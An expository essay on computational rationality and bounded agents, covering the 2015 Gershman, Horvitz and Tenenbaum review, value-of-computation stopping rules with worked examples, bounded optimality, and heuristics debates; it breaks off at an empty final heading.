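# Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum's "Computational Rationality" as an account of bounded agents

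## What the 2015 paper claimed and where its ideas came from

Computational rationality is the theory that an intelligent agent (a person, an animal or a machine) looks for the action with the best expected result, taking into account the time and effort of looking. Its best-known statement is *Computational rationality*, a short review in the journal *Science* by Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015). They argued that artificial intelligence, cognitive science and neuroscience were all moving towards this view. Samuel Gershman was a psychologist at Harvard, Eric Horvitz an AI researcher at Microsoft and Joshua Tenenbaum a cognitive scientist at MIT.

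"Computational Rationality" opens with a driver who is on the way to give an important presentation and sees a traffic jam ahead. The next exit is the last one for several miles, and the driver has a few seconds to decide whether to take it. In one sense the problem is easy, because the driver only has to pick the route more likely to get there on time. But the driver can't consider every way the journey might go, and so also has to decide how much to think and how to make room for it. The driver could make a snap judgement or imagine the next few miles of each route, and could stop rehearsing the talk to free up some attention, or even pull over to think without having to steer. The driver has to make these decisions about thinking in the same few seconds.

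### Expected utility, and why it is hard to maximize

The usual standard for a good choice under uncertainty is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of [probability of the outcome, given the action × utility of the outcome]

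The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry compares two gambles. The first gives an even chance of losing 10 euros or winning 20. If utility is just money, its expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. In the second, the loss is twice as likely as the win, so the expected utility is zero and the first gamble is better. For the driver, suppose arriving on time is worth 1 and arriving late is worth 0. Then the expected utility of a route is the probability of arriving on time by that route.

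The sum in this formula can have millions of terms. Suppose the driver's journey has only ten junctions, with two possible turnings and three possible states of traffic at each. There are then 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible journeys, and the calculation requires a probability for each one.

Working out the probabilities is a separate problem. AI researchers often store them in a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node stands for an uncertain fact and an arrow from A to B means that the probability of B depends directly on A. For example, an accident makes a jam more likely, and a jam makes a late arrival more likely. A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion entries. The network stores the same information far more compactly, but computing an answer from it can still take very long. Gershman and colleagues cite a proof by the computer scientist Gregory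 Cooper that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. This means that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but, most computer scientists believe, not always quick to find. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman wrote in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989) that computing time should therefore grow exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of hypotheses and pieces of evidence.

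Cooper's proof is about the worst case. Many networks are easy, and the proof doesn't show that the driver's own problem is hard. The difficulty comes from networks in which several paths connect the same two facts. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, noted that complex fields like medicine often need such networks. So an engineer has little hope of finding one exact method that is fast on every network, and has to plan on approximating.

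### Thinking about how to think

An agent that approximates must decide which approximation to use and how much of it to do, which is the driver's second problem in a general form. Gershman and colleagues split the agent's reasoning into two levels. Base-level reasoning is about what to do in the world, and includes the driver's guesses about how long the jam will last and how slow the side road is. Metareasoning is about which base-level computations to run and when to stop them. The same standard applies at both levels. Another second of thought is worthwhile if the expected improvement in the choice of route outweighs the loss from the delay.

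Metareasoning takes time too. If the driver must first work out how long to think, and before that how long to spend working it out, the car will pass the exit before the driver decides. In a 1987 footnote, Horvitz warned of an infinite regress unless designers limited metalevel effort, and he expected them to find those limits by experiment or rule of thumb. Gershman and colleagues also allow for an agent that needs less computation because it follows a policy worked out beforehand. A driver who always takes the last exit before a visible jam does no metareasoning on the spot.

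This brings in all three of the core ideas with which Gershman and colleagues close their review:

1. Intelligent agents form beliefs and plan actions in order to maximize expected utility.
2. The ideal calculation may be intractable for real problems, meaning that no general method is fast enough to be practical. Rational algorithms can approximate it well, and what these algorithms maximize is a broader expected utility that includes the costs of computation.
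3. An agent's algorithms can themselves be fitted to its needs, either offline, by engineering or evolution, or online, by metareasoning that picks the best approximation for the situation.

Taking into account the time and other resources that computation uses changes what counts as a mistake. A driver who takes the exit after thinking for one second, and later hears that the jam cleared at once, may still have chosen as well as anyone could have in that second.

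The third idea is broad enough to cover both a reflex that evolution wired in and a careful comparison of methods. Gershman and colleagues call the hardwired policies "heuristic" because they are rational only in the range of situations they evolved to handle. Breadth is desirable in a single theory of rats, people and chess programs, but it is also a risk, because almost any behavior is the best available under *some* assumption about how much time and effort thinking takes. The theory therefore rules out very little until a researcher establishes that amount independently.

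### Where the ideas came from

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its modern foundation in 1944, starting from conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version has three conditions. First, the agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings don't run in circles. Second, no gamble is infinitely better than another. Third, if the agent prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportions doesn't reverse the preference. An agent that meets all three conditions chooses as if it assigned utilities to outcomes and maximized their expected value.

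This result does not include the cost of the calculation. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the gap in 1967 with the example of a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things the person already knows, so the theory requires the person to compute it, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

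The British statistician I. J. Good proposed taking the time and effort of reasoning into account in *Rational Decisions* (1952), which developed a lecture he gave to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. Horvitz and colleagues credit him with distinguishing Type I rationality, which is inference that obeys the axioms of decision theory however much time and effort it takes, from Type II rationality, which takes that time and effort into account. In 1968 Good applied the idea to game-playing programs, which can't examine every line of play and have to choose among them.

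Herbert Simon came to the problem from economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) offered a model of choice for organisms "of limited computational ability". In the 1955 version, he described the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has ample knowledge, stable preferences and enough computational skill to find the best option. Simon wanted to replace this figure with one with the information and computing power of real organisms. He named the idea bounded rationality in 1957.

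Simon and his colleagues later studied heuristics, simple rules of choice that ignore some of the available information. According to Gershman and colleagues, this approach came to dominate a large part of AI. For decades, many AI researchers thought probability and utility theory were too inflexible and intractable to be much use. Good kept the expected-utility calculation and added a cost to it, while Simon's followers mostly looked for a replacement. Much of the problem that "Computational Rationality" addresses comes from Simon, but its method is closer to Good's.

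Horvitz, then a researcher in medical computing at Stanford, took up that method in 1987, citing both Good and Simon. He complained that the classical theory covered only a small part of the job. Its axioms keep beliefs and preferences consistent, but they don't specify which facts an engineer should put in the model, how much detail to include, or which inference method to run when time is short. He also objected to a habit in computer science of treating an unfinished computation as worthless, although a doctor can often use a rough probability.

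His example is a patient in intensive care whose breathing is getting worse. A program has to decide whether to start a costly treatment, and the decision depends on the probability of a certain condition. The program has three ways to get at that probability:

- Random simulation is slow to become precise but ends up the most precise.
- A simplified network, which leaves out the less important dependencies, improves quickly at first and then falls behind.
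- A stored default rule is ready almost at once and never gets any better.

Each method's value rises with the quality of its answer and falls as the patient waits. With moderate urgency, simulation is best. If the patient's oxygen becomes critically low, the simplified network is better than simulation, and if blood pressure suddenly collapses, the stored rule may be best. Horvitz wrote that time pressure can "convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics". He drew the curves in this example to show the logic and reported no measurements. Two years later he, Cooper and David Heckerman turned the scheme into a formula for the value of further computing, as part of a medical project called Protos.

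This example already contains the second half of the 2015 thesis. Once an expected-utility calculation includes the utility lost to delay, a heuristic becomes one of the options the calculation can select rather than a rival to expected utility.

### What each field brought

The 2015 review extends this line of thought from medical software to minds and brains. Gershman and colleagues write that the three fields developed together, mostly separated in the second half of the twentieth century, and were now converging again.

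AI contributed the computational methods. In the late 1980s AI researchers returned to probability, partly because applications like medicine required sound reasoning about risk. They developed Bayesian networks, a range of approximate methods for computing with them, and metareasoning to control the computation. By 2015 there were working systems that relied on approximate inference, and "Computational Rationality" gives IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and Google's self-driving car as examples.

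In the 1950s, psychologists began to describe people as "intuitive statisticians". In the 1970s and 1980s, Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and others documented systematic errors in how people judge probabilities and make decisions, and some of their colleagues gave up on probability theory as a model of the mind. Gershman and colleagues think that both sides may have been right. People might estimate probabilities by sampling, that is, by drawing hypotheses at random in proportion to how probable they are. With many samples the estimate approaches the exact answer, but sampling takes time. Little is at stake in most everyday decisions, so it can be better to draw only one or a few samples. Someone who did this would make errors that look like fallacies while still making good use of limited time.

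The paper drew on evidence from neuroscience that animals seem to have two systems for choosing actions. A flexible planning system searches through a model of the world, while a second system uses much less computation by looking up stored values, and produces habits. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum suggest that the brain could choose between them simply by having the second system learn a stored value for the act of calling the planning system. This would be metareasoning that takes very little computation.

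Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum point to the use of the same tools in different fields as evidence of convergence. The clearest example is the particle filter, an algorithm that tracks moving objects by carrying a limited set of guesses forward in time. Google's car used particle filters to follow the traffic around it, and psychologists used them to model how people keep track of moving dots on a screen. Likewise, the habits of a well-trained animal resemble the answers that AI engineers compute in advance and store for quick use.

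The agreement among the three fields is weaker evidence for this view than it would be if they had reached it independently. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that cognitive scientists and neuroscientists often took these ideas from AI researchers, and sometimes influenced them in return. People who share tools tend to produce similar models. Moreover, showing that the brain uses a similar algorithm doesn't show that it weighs whether running it is worthwhile. When a rat pauses at a fork, cells in its hippocampus that represent places fire in sequence, as though the animal were looking ahead along each path. Gershman and colleagues say nobody knew whether this looking-ahead was sensitive to the value of the computation. They also concede that their account of human biases "rests crucially" on the brain having some mechanism that responds to the resources that thinking uses.

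### A review and a promise

Gershman and colleagues published the six-page paper on 17 July 2015 as a review in a special section on artificial intelligence. It reports no new experiment. As is common in reviews, they cite their own work, and 14 of the 61 references have at least one of the three as an author. They admit that a genuine unifying theory "remains mostly a promise for the future", and they ask for studies that could confirm or disconfirm the role of cost-sensitive computation in human thought.

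In December 2015 the writer Pamela McCorduck chose the paper as the year's most important scientific news. In *Identifying The Principles, Perhaps The Laws, Of Intelligence*, she compared the project to Newton's discovery of the laws of motion. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum had claimed only that the project was promising.

The name wasn't new either. Lewis, Howes and Singh had used it in *Computational Rationality* (2014) for their own framework in psychology. They avoided "bounded rationality" because many people had come to associate that term with rejecting optimality altogether. The 2015 review cites their paper as support for metareasoning in humans, not as the source of the name. Citing it for human metareasoning is slightly odd, because Lewis and colleagues treat the optimizing in their framework as the theorist's tool and do not ascribe it to the person whose behavior they want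 to explain.

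## How an agent can decide when to stop thinking

An agent that counts the cost of thinking needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest rule measures the benefit and the cost of thinking in the same units of utility and subtracts one from the other:

net value = value of the result after t seconds of thinking − cost of t seconds of delay

Gershman and colleagues plot the value of the result and the loss from delay against thinking time. The value rises quickly at first and then levels off, while the loss rises in a straight line. The agent should stop where the gap between them is widest, because at that point another moment of thought gains as much value as it loses through delay.

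As an invented example, suppose the result is worth 1 − e^(−t/10) after t seconds of thought, and each second of delay subtracts 0.02. The result's value grows at a rate of 0.1 × e^(−t/10) per second, which falls to 0.02 after about 16 seconds. The agent should stop then, when the result is worth 0.80 and the delay has subtracted 0.32, leaving a net value of 0.48. If the delay penalty doubles to 0.04 per second, the best time to stop moves to about 9 seconds and the net value drops to 0.23. If the penalty is 0.1 per second or more, the agent should act at once, because thinking never adds value faster than delay removes it.

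This calculation requires the agent to know both curves in advance. The agent usually doesn't, because it can't know how useful a computation will be before seeing the result.

### When the gain is uncertain

An agent can still average over the results it might get. This average gives the expected value of computation:

expected value of computation = expected utility of the best action after computing, averaged over the possible results − expected utility of the best action now − cost of computing

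Some invented numbers illustrate the driver's choice. The exit gives a 60% chance of arriving on time, and staying on the highway seems to give 50%. A few more seconds of looking ahead would show whether the highway's chance is 80% or 20%, which the driver thinks are equally likely. The driver would stay in the first case and exit in the second, so the average chance after looking is ½ × 80% + ½ × 60% = 70%. That is 10 percentage points better than exiting immediately, before subtracting any loss from the delay. But if looking could only change the highway's chance to 55% or 45%, the driver would take the exit either way, so looking would not improve the chance of arriving on time.

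The medical program Protos applied this rule to emergencies. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes how it chose between two treatments when the right one depended on the probability of a certain condition. Protos computed that probability with an algorithm called bounded conditioning, which splits a Bayesian network into simpler problems and solves the most informative ones first. The algorithm always has an upper and a lower bound on the true probability, and the bounds move closer together as it runs.

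Protos also needed an estimate of how much harm a delay would do. Horvitz and Rutledge measured this harm in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. Rutledge, an emergency physician, acted as the expert and judged what risk of death he would accept to be cured instantly rather than receive ordinary treatment after a given delay.

The utilities set a threshold for the probability of a severe case, above which treatment is the better choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that treating a severe case has a utility of 0.8 and leaving it untreated 0.2, while treating a mild case has a utility of 0.7 and leaving it untreated 1. The threshold is then 1/3. If delay cuts the utility of treating a severe case to 0.5, the threshold rises to 1/2, because late treatment does less good and is just as risky. So while Protos was computing, the bounds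 on the probability were narrowing and the threshold was changing.

Protos repeated a short cycle:

1. It estimated the expected value of computing for one more short interval, treating every probability between the two bounds as equally likely.
2. If the estimate was positive, it ran bounded conditioning for that interval.
3. If the estimate was zero or negative, it stopped and recommended the treatment that was best at the midpoint of the bounds.

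In one case the patient had either a life-threatening breathing problem, which called for dangerous ventilation therapy, or a minor reaction. Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy. The exact probability, computed afterwards, supported the same choice, although Horvitz and Rutledge note that this doesn't always happen. When they reran the case with delay made less harmful, Protos continued for 40 seconds, until the upper bound fell below the threshold, which proved that the therapy was the wrong choice.

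In another case, the patient had either heart failure or low blood volume. The two conditions look similar but need opposite treatments, and giving the wrong one can kill the patient. With average urgency, Protos took 115 seconds to recommend treatment for heart failure. When Horvitz and Rutledge lowered the patient's blood pressure, which made delay more dangerous, Protos gave the same recommendation after 30 seconds.

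These cases show how the rule works, but not that a hospital needed it. Horvitz and Rutledge say that several other algorithms, including exact ones, could solve these networks faster than bounded conditioning could. They used bounded conditioning because its bounds tighten steadily and predictably, and they expected the approach to be most useful for larger networks.

Protos made myopic estimates, calculated as if the program would act right after the next interval. Sometimes the estimate stayed positive for several intervals while the patient's expected utility kept falling. At other times the estimate dropped to zero and later became positive again, so a program that stopped at the first zero would have missed some useful computing. Horvitz and Rutledge therefore added analyses that looked two or more steps ahead.

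### Thinking as a series of choices

Looking further ahead requires a model of the whole process of thinking. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, describe it as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for a series of choices with uncertain results. It has four parts:

- **States.** A state is the list of results that the agent has computed so far.
- **Choices.** In each state the agent either runs another computation or stops.
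- **Cost.** Each computation costs a fixed amount c.
- **Stopping reward.** An agent that stops gets the expected utility of the action that now looks best.

The best policy maximizes the expected stopping reward minus c times the expected number of computations.

One of Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum's models has two options. The first has a known value, say 0.5. The second is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the agent initially treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes, but each simulation reduces its total reward by c. After s successes in n simulations, the agent estimates the second option's value as (s + 1)/(n + 2).

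| Results so far | Estimate for the unknown option | Reward for stopping now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 1 success | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 1 failure | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 2 successes | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 2 successes, 1 failure | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| 1 success, 2 failures | 2/5 | 0.50 |

The first simulation is equally likely to succeed or fail, so the average reward after it is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 7/12. This is 1/12, or about 0.083, more than the agent would get by stopping at once. If c is 0.01, the simulation is worth running.

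Now suppose the simulation succeeds. The unknown option looks better, with an estimate of 2/3. Another simulation would succeed with probability 2/3 and raise the estimate to 3/4, or fail and lower it to 1/2. The average reward would be 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as without another simulation. Even after a failure, the unknown option would be no worse than the known one, so a single simulation can't give the agent a reason to switch. An agent using a myopic analysis therefore expects no gain and stops.

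But the agent could plan to run one more simulation, and then another only if that one fails. After one success and one failure the two options look equally good, and a further simulation raises the average reward from 0.50 to 0.55. The plan's average reward is therefore 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.55 = 0.6833, a gain of 0.0167. The plan always needs one simulation and needs a second with probability 1/3, so at c = 0.01 its expected cost is 0.0133. Since the gain exceeds the cost, the plan is worth carrying out, and an agent that followed the myopic analysis would stop too early.

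Hay and colleagues prove that myopic analysis can lead an agent to stop thinking too early but never too late, because whenever it favors another computation, the best policy also continues. They also prove that stopping is right if a myopic analysis favors stopping both now and in every state the agent could still reach.

This second result limits how long the agent should think. Each new simulation changes the estimate less than the one before, and after n simulations the next one can gain at most 0.25/(n + 3). Once this is no greater than c, a myopic analysis stops in every later state, so the best policy stops too. The best policy therefore never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations. At c = 0.01 the limit is 22, and at c = 0.001 it is 247.

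Some problems have no limit on how many computations the best policy might run. Suppose the agent knows that the unknown option's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3. Then only the difference between the numbers of simulated successes and failures matters. If the two are equal after a hundred simulations, the agent has the same beliefs as when it started, so if it was right to start thinking, it is right to continue. An agent following the best policy can therefore, with bad luck, use more computation than the decision is worth. Very long runs are extremely unlikely, though, and the average number of computations always has a limit.

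In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) measured how much an agent loses by using the myopic rule in a version of this model with two to five unknown options and a range of penalties for computing. With those penalties subtracted, the best policy earned 0.660 on average and the myopic rule 0.60, about 9% less. The myopic rule still did far better than a policy that always computed as much as it could, which earned only 0.20.

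Better approximations closed most of the gap. Hay and colleagues' earlier "blinkered" policy, which plans any number of computations ahead but considers only one option at a time, earned 0.656. Callaway and colleagues trained a program to estimate the value of a computation from its cost and three simpler quantities: its myopic value (usually too low), the value of perfect information about every option (usually too high), and the value of perfect information about only the option being simulated. The trained program earned 0.654. The blinkered policy is hard to apply to planning, where one computation can affect the value of several plans. On planning problems, the trained program did better than an adapted version of the blinkered policy.

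### A test in Go

Hay and colleagues also tried their ideas on the board game Go. Many Go programs of the time used Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many games from the current position. The standard rule for deciding which moves to simulate, called UCT, favors moves that have done well so far and gives a bonus to moves that have rarely been simulated.

UCT comes from the mathematics of slot machines, where every trial risks money. Hay and colleagues argue that this is the wrong model for thinking, because simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and only the move that the program finally plays affects the game. UCT therefore explores poor-looking moves too little, and it also has no rule for when to stop.

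A modified version of the Go program Pachi chose which first moves to simulate by estimating how much further simulation could improve its choice. When the estimate fell below a threshold, the program played a move and saved its unused simulations for later turns. It played the UCT version of Pachi on a small 9×9 board, with 1,000 games at each setting. It did best with 10,000 simulations per move, winning 64% of games.

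This was a clear advantage in 2012, although Go programs that learn by playing against themselves have since far surpassed both players. The test also didn't settle how much a simulation must be expected to help before it is worth running. In theory, it should help more now than it would if the program saved it for a later move. Hay and colleagues weren't sure that anyone could estimate this later benefit accurately, so they tried several thresholds and used one with which the program won often.

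### Allocating search in 2026

Tuisov's *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) takes up the same problem, giving a general theory for programs that compute first and act only at the end. It covers game search as well as route-finding algorithms such as A*, which looks for the shortest path through a network. Tuisov shows that a common variant, weighted A*, explores paths in the same order as a myopic value-of-computation rule would, under some strong assumptions, including that examining a point in the network reveals the best route through it.

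Tuisov also proves that the most informative computation can be a very poor choice. Suppose an agent is unsure about two facts. The first is a coin toss, and a wrong guess about it costs 0.01. The second is true with probability 10%, and a wrong guess about it costs 1. Learning the first fact gives more information (1 bit, against about 0.47), but it saves an expected loss of only 0.005. Learning the second saves 0.1, or 20 times as much. (The numbers here are invented, but the proof works the same way.)

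Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) apply similar reasoning in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* to agents that can't see the full state of the world, such as a robot with poor sensors. A planner for such an agent normally considers every observation it might make after every action. With 3 actions and 10 observations, there are 810,000 possible histories after four steps, but only 81 if the planner ignores the observations. Their method considers observations only where doing so would improve the plan's value by more than a chosen percentage. They prove a limit on how much value this can lose, and in simulations their planner outperformed the methods they compared it with on several standard problems.

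An agent can also learn from experience how long to think. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) took game-playing programs that combine a neural network with tree search, and trained a second, much smaller network to choose how much to search before each move. The games themselves penalized long thinking, so the researchers didn't have to set a penalty. In Pac-Man the ghosts keep moving while the program plans, and in Speed Go its clock runs down. The small network runs so quickly that choosing how long to think takes almost no time.

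In 9×9 Speed Go, where an expected score of 0.5 means an even match, the trained program scored 0.59 and the best program with a fixed amount of search per move scored 0.51. In Tetris the trained program scored 45.6 against 27.6, and it also won, by smaller margins, in Pac-Man and Snake. In those three games every program ran the same average number of simulations per frame, so the gain came from thinking at better times. In Pac-Man it reacted at once when a ghost was close and planned further ahead when the ghosts were far away. But the method needs a perfect simulator of the game, which is rarely available for real problems.

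A program can also learn from a substitute for the value of computation, though this is riskier. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a system that predicts the results of possible plans and can refine each prediction up to four times. It defines the value of another refinement as the expected improvement in task performance minus a penalty for the computation. But the part of the system that decides whether to continue learns from how much each refinement reduces the prediction error, and a more accurate prediction is useful only if it leads to a better plan.

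Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, reports what can go wrong with a substitute. Braun trained a chess program by having it play against itself. At each move the program runs a tree search, and its neural network then learns to predict the search's conclusions. Searching less in easy positions should leave more computation for hard ones, so Braun tried three ways of doing this.

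The first idea was to stop searching once one move was far ahead of the others. Data from earlier searches showed that this would often stop the search in contested positions, where more searching helped most, and Braun dropped the idea before testing it in games.

For the second attempt, Braun trained the network to estimate how close a short search would come to the conclusions of a long one, and used those estimates to divide up the search. The match with long searches improved, but the program learned less and ended up roughly 60 to 100 points lower on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. Braun thinks this is probably because short searches mostly repeated what the network already predicted, which was accurate enough in easy positions but gave it little new to learn from.

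In the third attempt, a trained component monitored each search and decided when to end it. At its most aggressive setting it skipped about 14% of the search, but training ran only about 3% faster and Braun found no clear change in playing strength. The search ran at the same time as the network's training, which was usually the slower of the two, so most of the skipped search had added almost no time. Braun went back to a fixed limit for every move, which rose in stages from 300 to 800 simulations during training.

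## Rival accounts of rational choice with limited computation

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed judging an agent's whole program, rather than one computation at a time as a rule for the value of computation does. They called a program bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would do better on average in the environments where the agent has to act.

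### Judging whole programs

Suppose a machine runs a program l, and each environment it might face has a known probability. The value of the program is

V(l) = sum over environments of [probability of the environment × utility of what happens when the machine runs l there]

The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest V among all the programs the machine can run. This formula has no separate penalty for time spent thinking. A slow program scores badly because the world changes while it runs.

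A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find perfect moves, but it would run out of time and lose every game. No program can play perfectly within the time limit, so perfect rationality is unattainable. Bounded optimality requires only the best program that the machine can run within that limit. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score under tournament rules.

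Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads addresses and has to send each letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three ways of reading an address (these numbers are adapted from theirs):

| Method | Running time | Value of its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 seconds | 0.3 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the next letter always arrives after 10 seconds, the best program runs only the slow method. The best program changes if the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment during the 10 seconds and the machine must then use the best answer it has. The slow method finishes in time only 30% of the time, so alone it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The fast method alone is worth 0.24 and the medium one 0.25. Running the fast method and then the medium one is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30, and no other combination does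 better. Russell and Subramanian prove that a single method is always enough when the deadline is known, or when each second of delay lowers the answer's value by the same amount, but a sequence can be better when the deadline is unpredictable.

Russell and Subramanian doubted that anyone could make I. J. Good's Type II rationality, which counts the cost of deliberating, equally precise. They asked what exactly the agent is supposed to maximize over. Good and Simon both seemed to mean all the ways of deliberating about a single decision. A chess program would then have to run whichever series of search steps leads to the best move in the time available. Finding that series can take more computing than choosing the move, and a program that runs a worse series no longer meets the standard. They concluded that the difficulty goes away only if the designer considers the program as a whole, over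 all the decisions it will face. They allowed that Good and Simon might have meant this.

Hay and colleagues' later model, which treats thinking as a series of choices, partly answers this objection. It defines the best way to deliberate exactly, as the optimal policy covering every state the agent's thinking could reach. However, it doesn't count the computation needed to find that policy.

The 2015 paper also accepts much of the rival view. Its third idea allows engineers or evolution to fit an agent's algorithms to its needs in advance, and Horvitz had used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987. The main remaining difference concerns metareasoning. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum treat it as a central part of intelligence, while for Russell and Subramanian it belongs in a program only if the program scores higher with it.

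The definition of bounded optimality doesn't help anyone find the best program. Russell and Subramanian could construct it for simple machines like the mail sorter, but not for chess, so they also defined a looser standard. Roughly, a program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match the best program for the original machine on all but the simplest problems.

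### A method for psychology

Lewis and colleagues turned bounded optimality into a way of explaining human behavior. The researcher specifies the environment to which the person has adapted, the machine (for example, how long each mental step takes and how much memory there is), and the utility function. They then derive the program that achieves the most utility on that machine and compare its behavior with people's.

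This method separates the computation needed to run a program, which the person does, from the computation needed to find it, which the scientist's computer does. The person may have acquired the program through evolution, culture, practice or instruction, and the method doesn't specify which. This separation answers the objection that optimizing is too hard for a human brain, but the objection may return if the method also has to explain how the person acquired the best program.

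### Rules that are good enough

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues reject optimization altogether. In their view, the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of fast heuristics that work well enough, each suited to certain situations. People can use these heuristics without a utility function or a measure of the time and effort that thinking takes. Gigerenzer and his colleagues therefore argue that researchers should first find out which heuristics people use, then ask where they succeed.

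A well-known example is the recognition heuristic. A person who has heard of only one of two foreign cities judges that one to be larger. Suppose this judgement is right 80% of the time, while someone who has heard of both cities is right 60% of the time and someone who has heard of neither is right half the time. Across all pairs of 100 cities, a person who recognizes every city scores 60%, while a person who recognizes only half of them scores about 68%. So a simple rule can save effort and also be more accurate than a judgement based on more knowledge.

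A defender of expected utility can reply that the better-informed person has lost a useful clue about which names are obscure. An ideal reasoner would still have this clue because it would remember how often it had come across each name. The reply is fair, but it supports Gigerenzer's practical point, since real people don't keep track of this.

The school's main objection to computational rationality is that taking into account the resources used in thinking makes the agent's problem harder. Besides the probabilities and utilities of the outcomes, the agent now needs to know what resources each possible computation would use and what it might learn from it. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, quote Gigerenzer, Ralph Hertwig and Thorsten Pachur as saying that optimization "becomes more demanding mathematically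 with each constraint added."

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, reply that people don't have to solve this problem themselves. They define the best heuristic for a situation as the one, among those a brain can run, with the highest value of

expected utility of the heuristic's result − expected cost of the time and mental resources it uses

They suggest that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good heuristics for most decisions, so a person can usually just apply one. They add that these processes are limited too, and that nobody should expect people's heuristics to be perfect.

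On this account the two schools often recommend the same behavior. One example is satisficing, Simon's rule of accepting the first option that is good enough. Suppose a person is looking through a set of gambles whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and can go back to an earlier one. If the best so far is worth a, looking at one more raises the best value by (10 − a)²/20 on average. When each look costs 0.2, the person should accept the first gamble worth 8 or more. When each look costs 0.8, the threshold falls to 6. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing is optimal for some decisions of this kind. The calculation also gives a reason for setting the threshold at 8 or 6, which Simon's rule alone does not.

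### The problem of choosing the rules

Something still has to match heuristics to situations. If the person does it, the regress of deciding how to decide returns. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people use further heuristics to choose heuristics, and the toolbox school can say the same. Both accounts then rely on evolution or learning to have produced a good set of heuristics.

Rich and colleagues proved that leaving the search for a good mind to evolution only moves the difficulty. They describe evolution's task as a computational problem. Given a set of situations, the actions available, a score for each action in each situation, and a class of possible minds, the problem is to find a mind in that class whose average score is high enough and that takes little enough computation to run. This is NP-hard for resource-rational minds, for adaptive toolboxes, and for minds made up entirely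 of specialized modules, a theory that some evolutionary psychologists favor.

Rich and colleagues start their proof from a problem known to be NP-hard. Given a list of possible three-person teams, the solver has to pick some of them so that every person is in exactly one team. With six people and the teams {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the solution is the first and last teams. With hundreds of people and thousands of possible teams, no known method is fast in every case. Rich and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle quickly into a question about which mind suits a set of situations. A fast general method for fitting minds to situations would therefore solve the team puzzles quickly too.

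The result is as much a problem for Gigerenzer's school as for Lieder and Griffiths, because the definition covers minds that are good enough as well as optimal ones. In Rich and colleagues' analysis, only the classical maximizer of expected utility is easy for evolution to find, because a short, fixed program can list every action and outcome and choose the best action. However, that program would take far too long to run.

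One reply is that the proof, like Cooper's proof about Bayesian networks, concerns the worst case. Evolution didn't need a method that works for every imaginable world, because it had only one to deal with. Rich and colleagues partly agree. They suspect that the world is "friendly" in some way, but point out that this isn't an explanation until somebody says what makes it friendly. One candidate is that similar minds usually have similar success, so small improvements can accumulate. Without some such condition, the search could take too long. Suppose a mind consisted of 100 rules, each on or off, and small changes gave no hint about which settings were better. There would be about 10³⁰ settings to try, and a trillion trials a second since life began, about four billion years ago, would have covered about a tenth of them.

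Another reply is that an agent can work out its policy in advance and reuse it for many decisions. A skill that takes 1,000 hours to learn and saves a minute each time has saved as much time as it took to learn after 60,000 uses. This helps explain habits and expertise, but it doesn't help with a search that takes longer than the history of life. Pointing out that evolution is partly random doesn't help either. Rich and colleagues argue that random search is subject to the same limits as any other computation, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

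An agent can stop the regress more simply by using a fixed, approximate rule for metareasoning, such as the myopic one, and counting the time the rule takes, as Protos did. But it then loses the guarantee that its rule is the best or close to it.

The proof therefore rules out "evolution found the best trade-off" as a complete explanation. It is compatible with a more modest claim, that people and animals have mechanisms that respond to how much time and effort thinking takes and that work well in familiar surroundings. Experiments are needed to test that claim.

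### What could count against the theory

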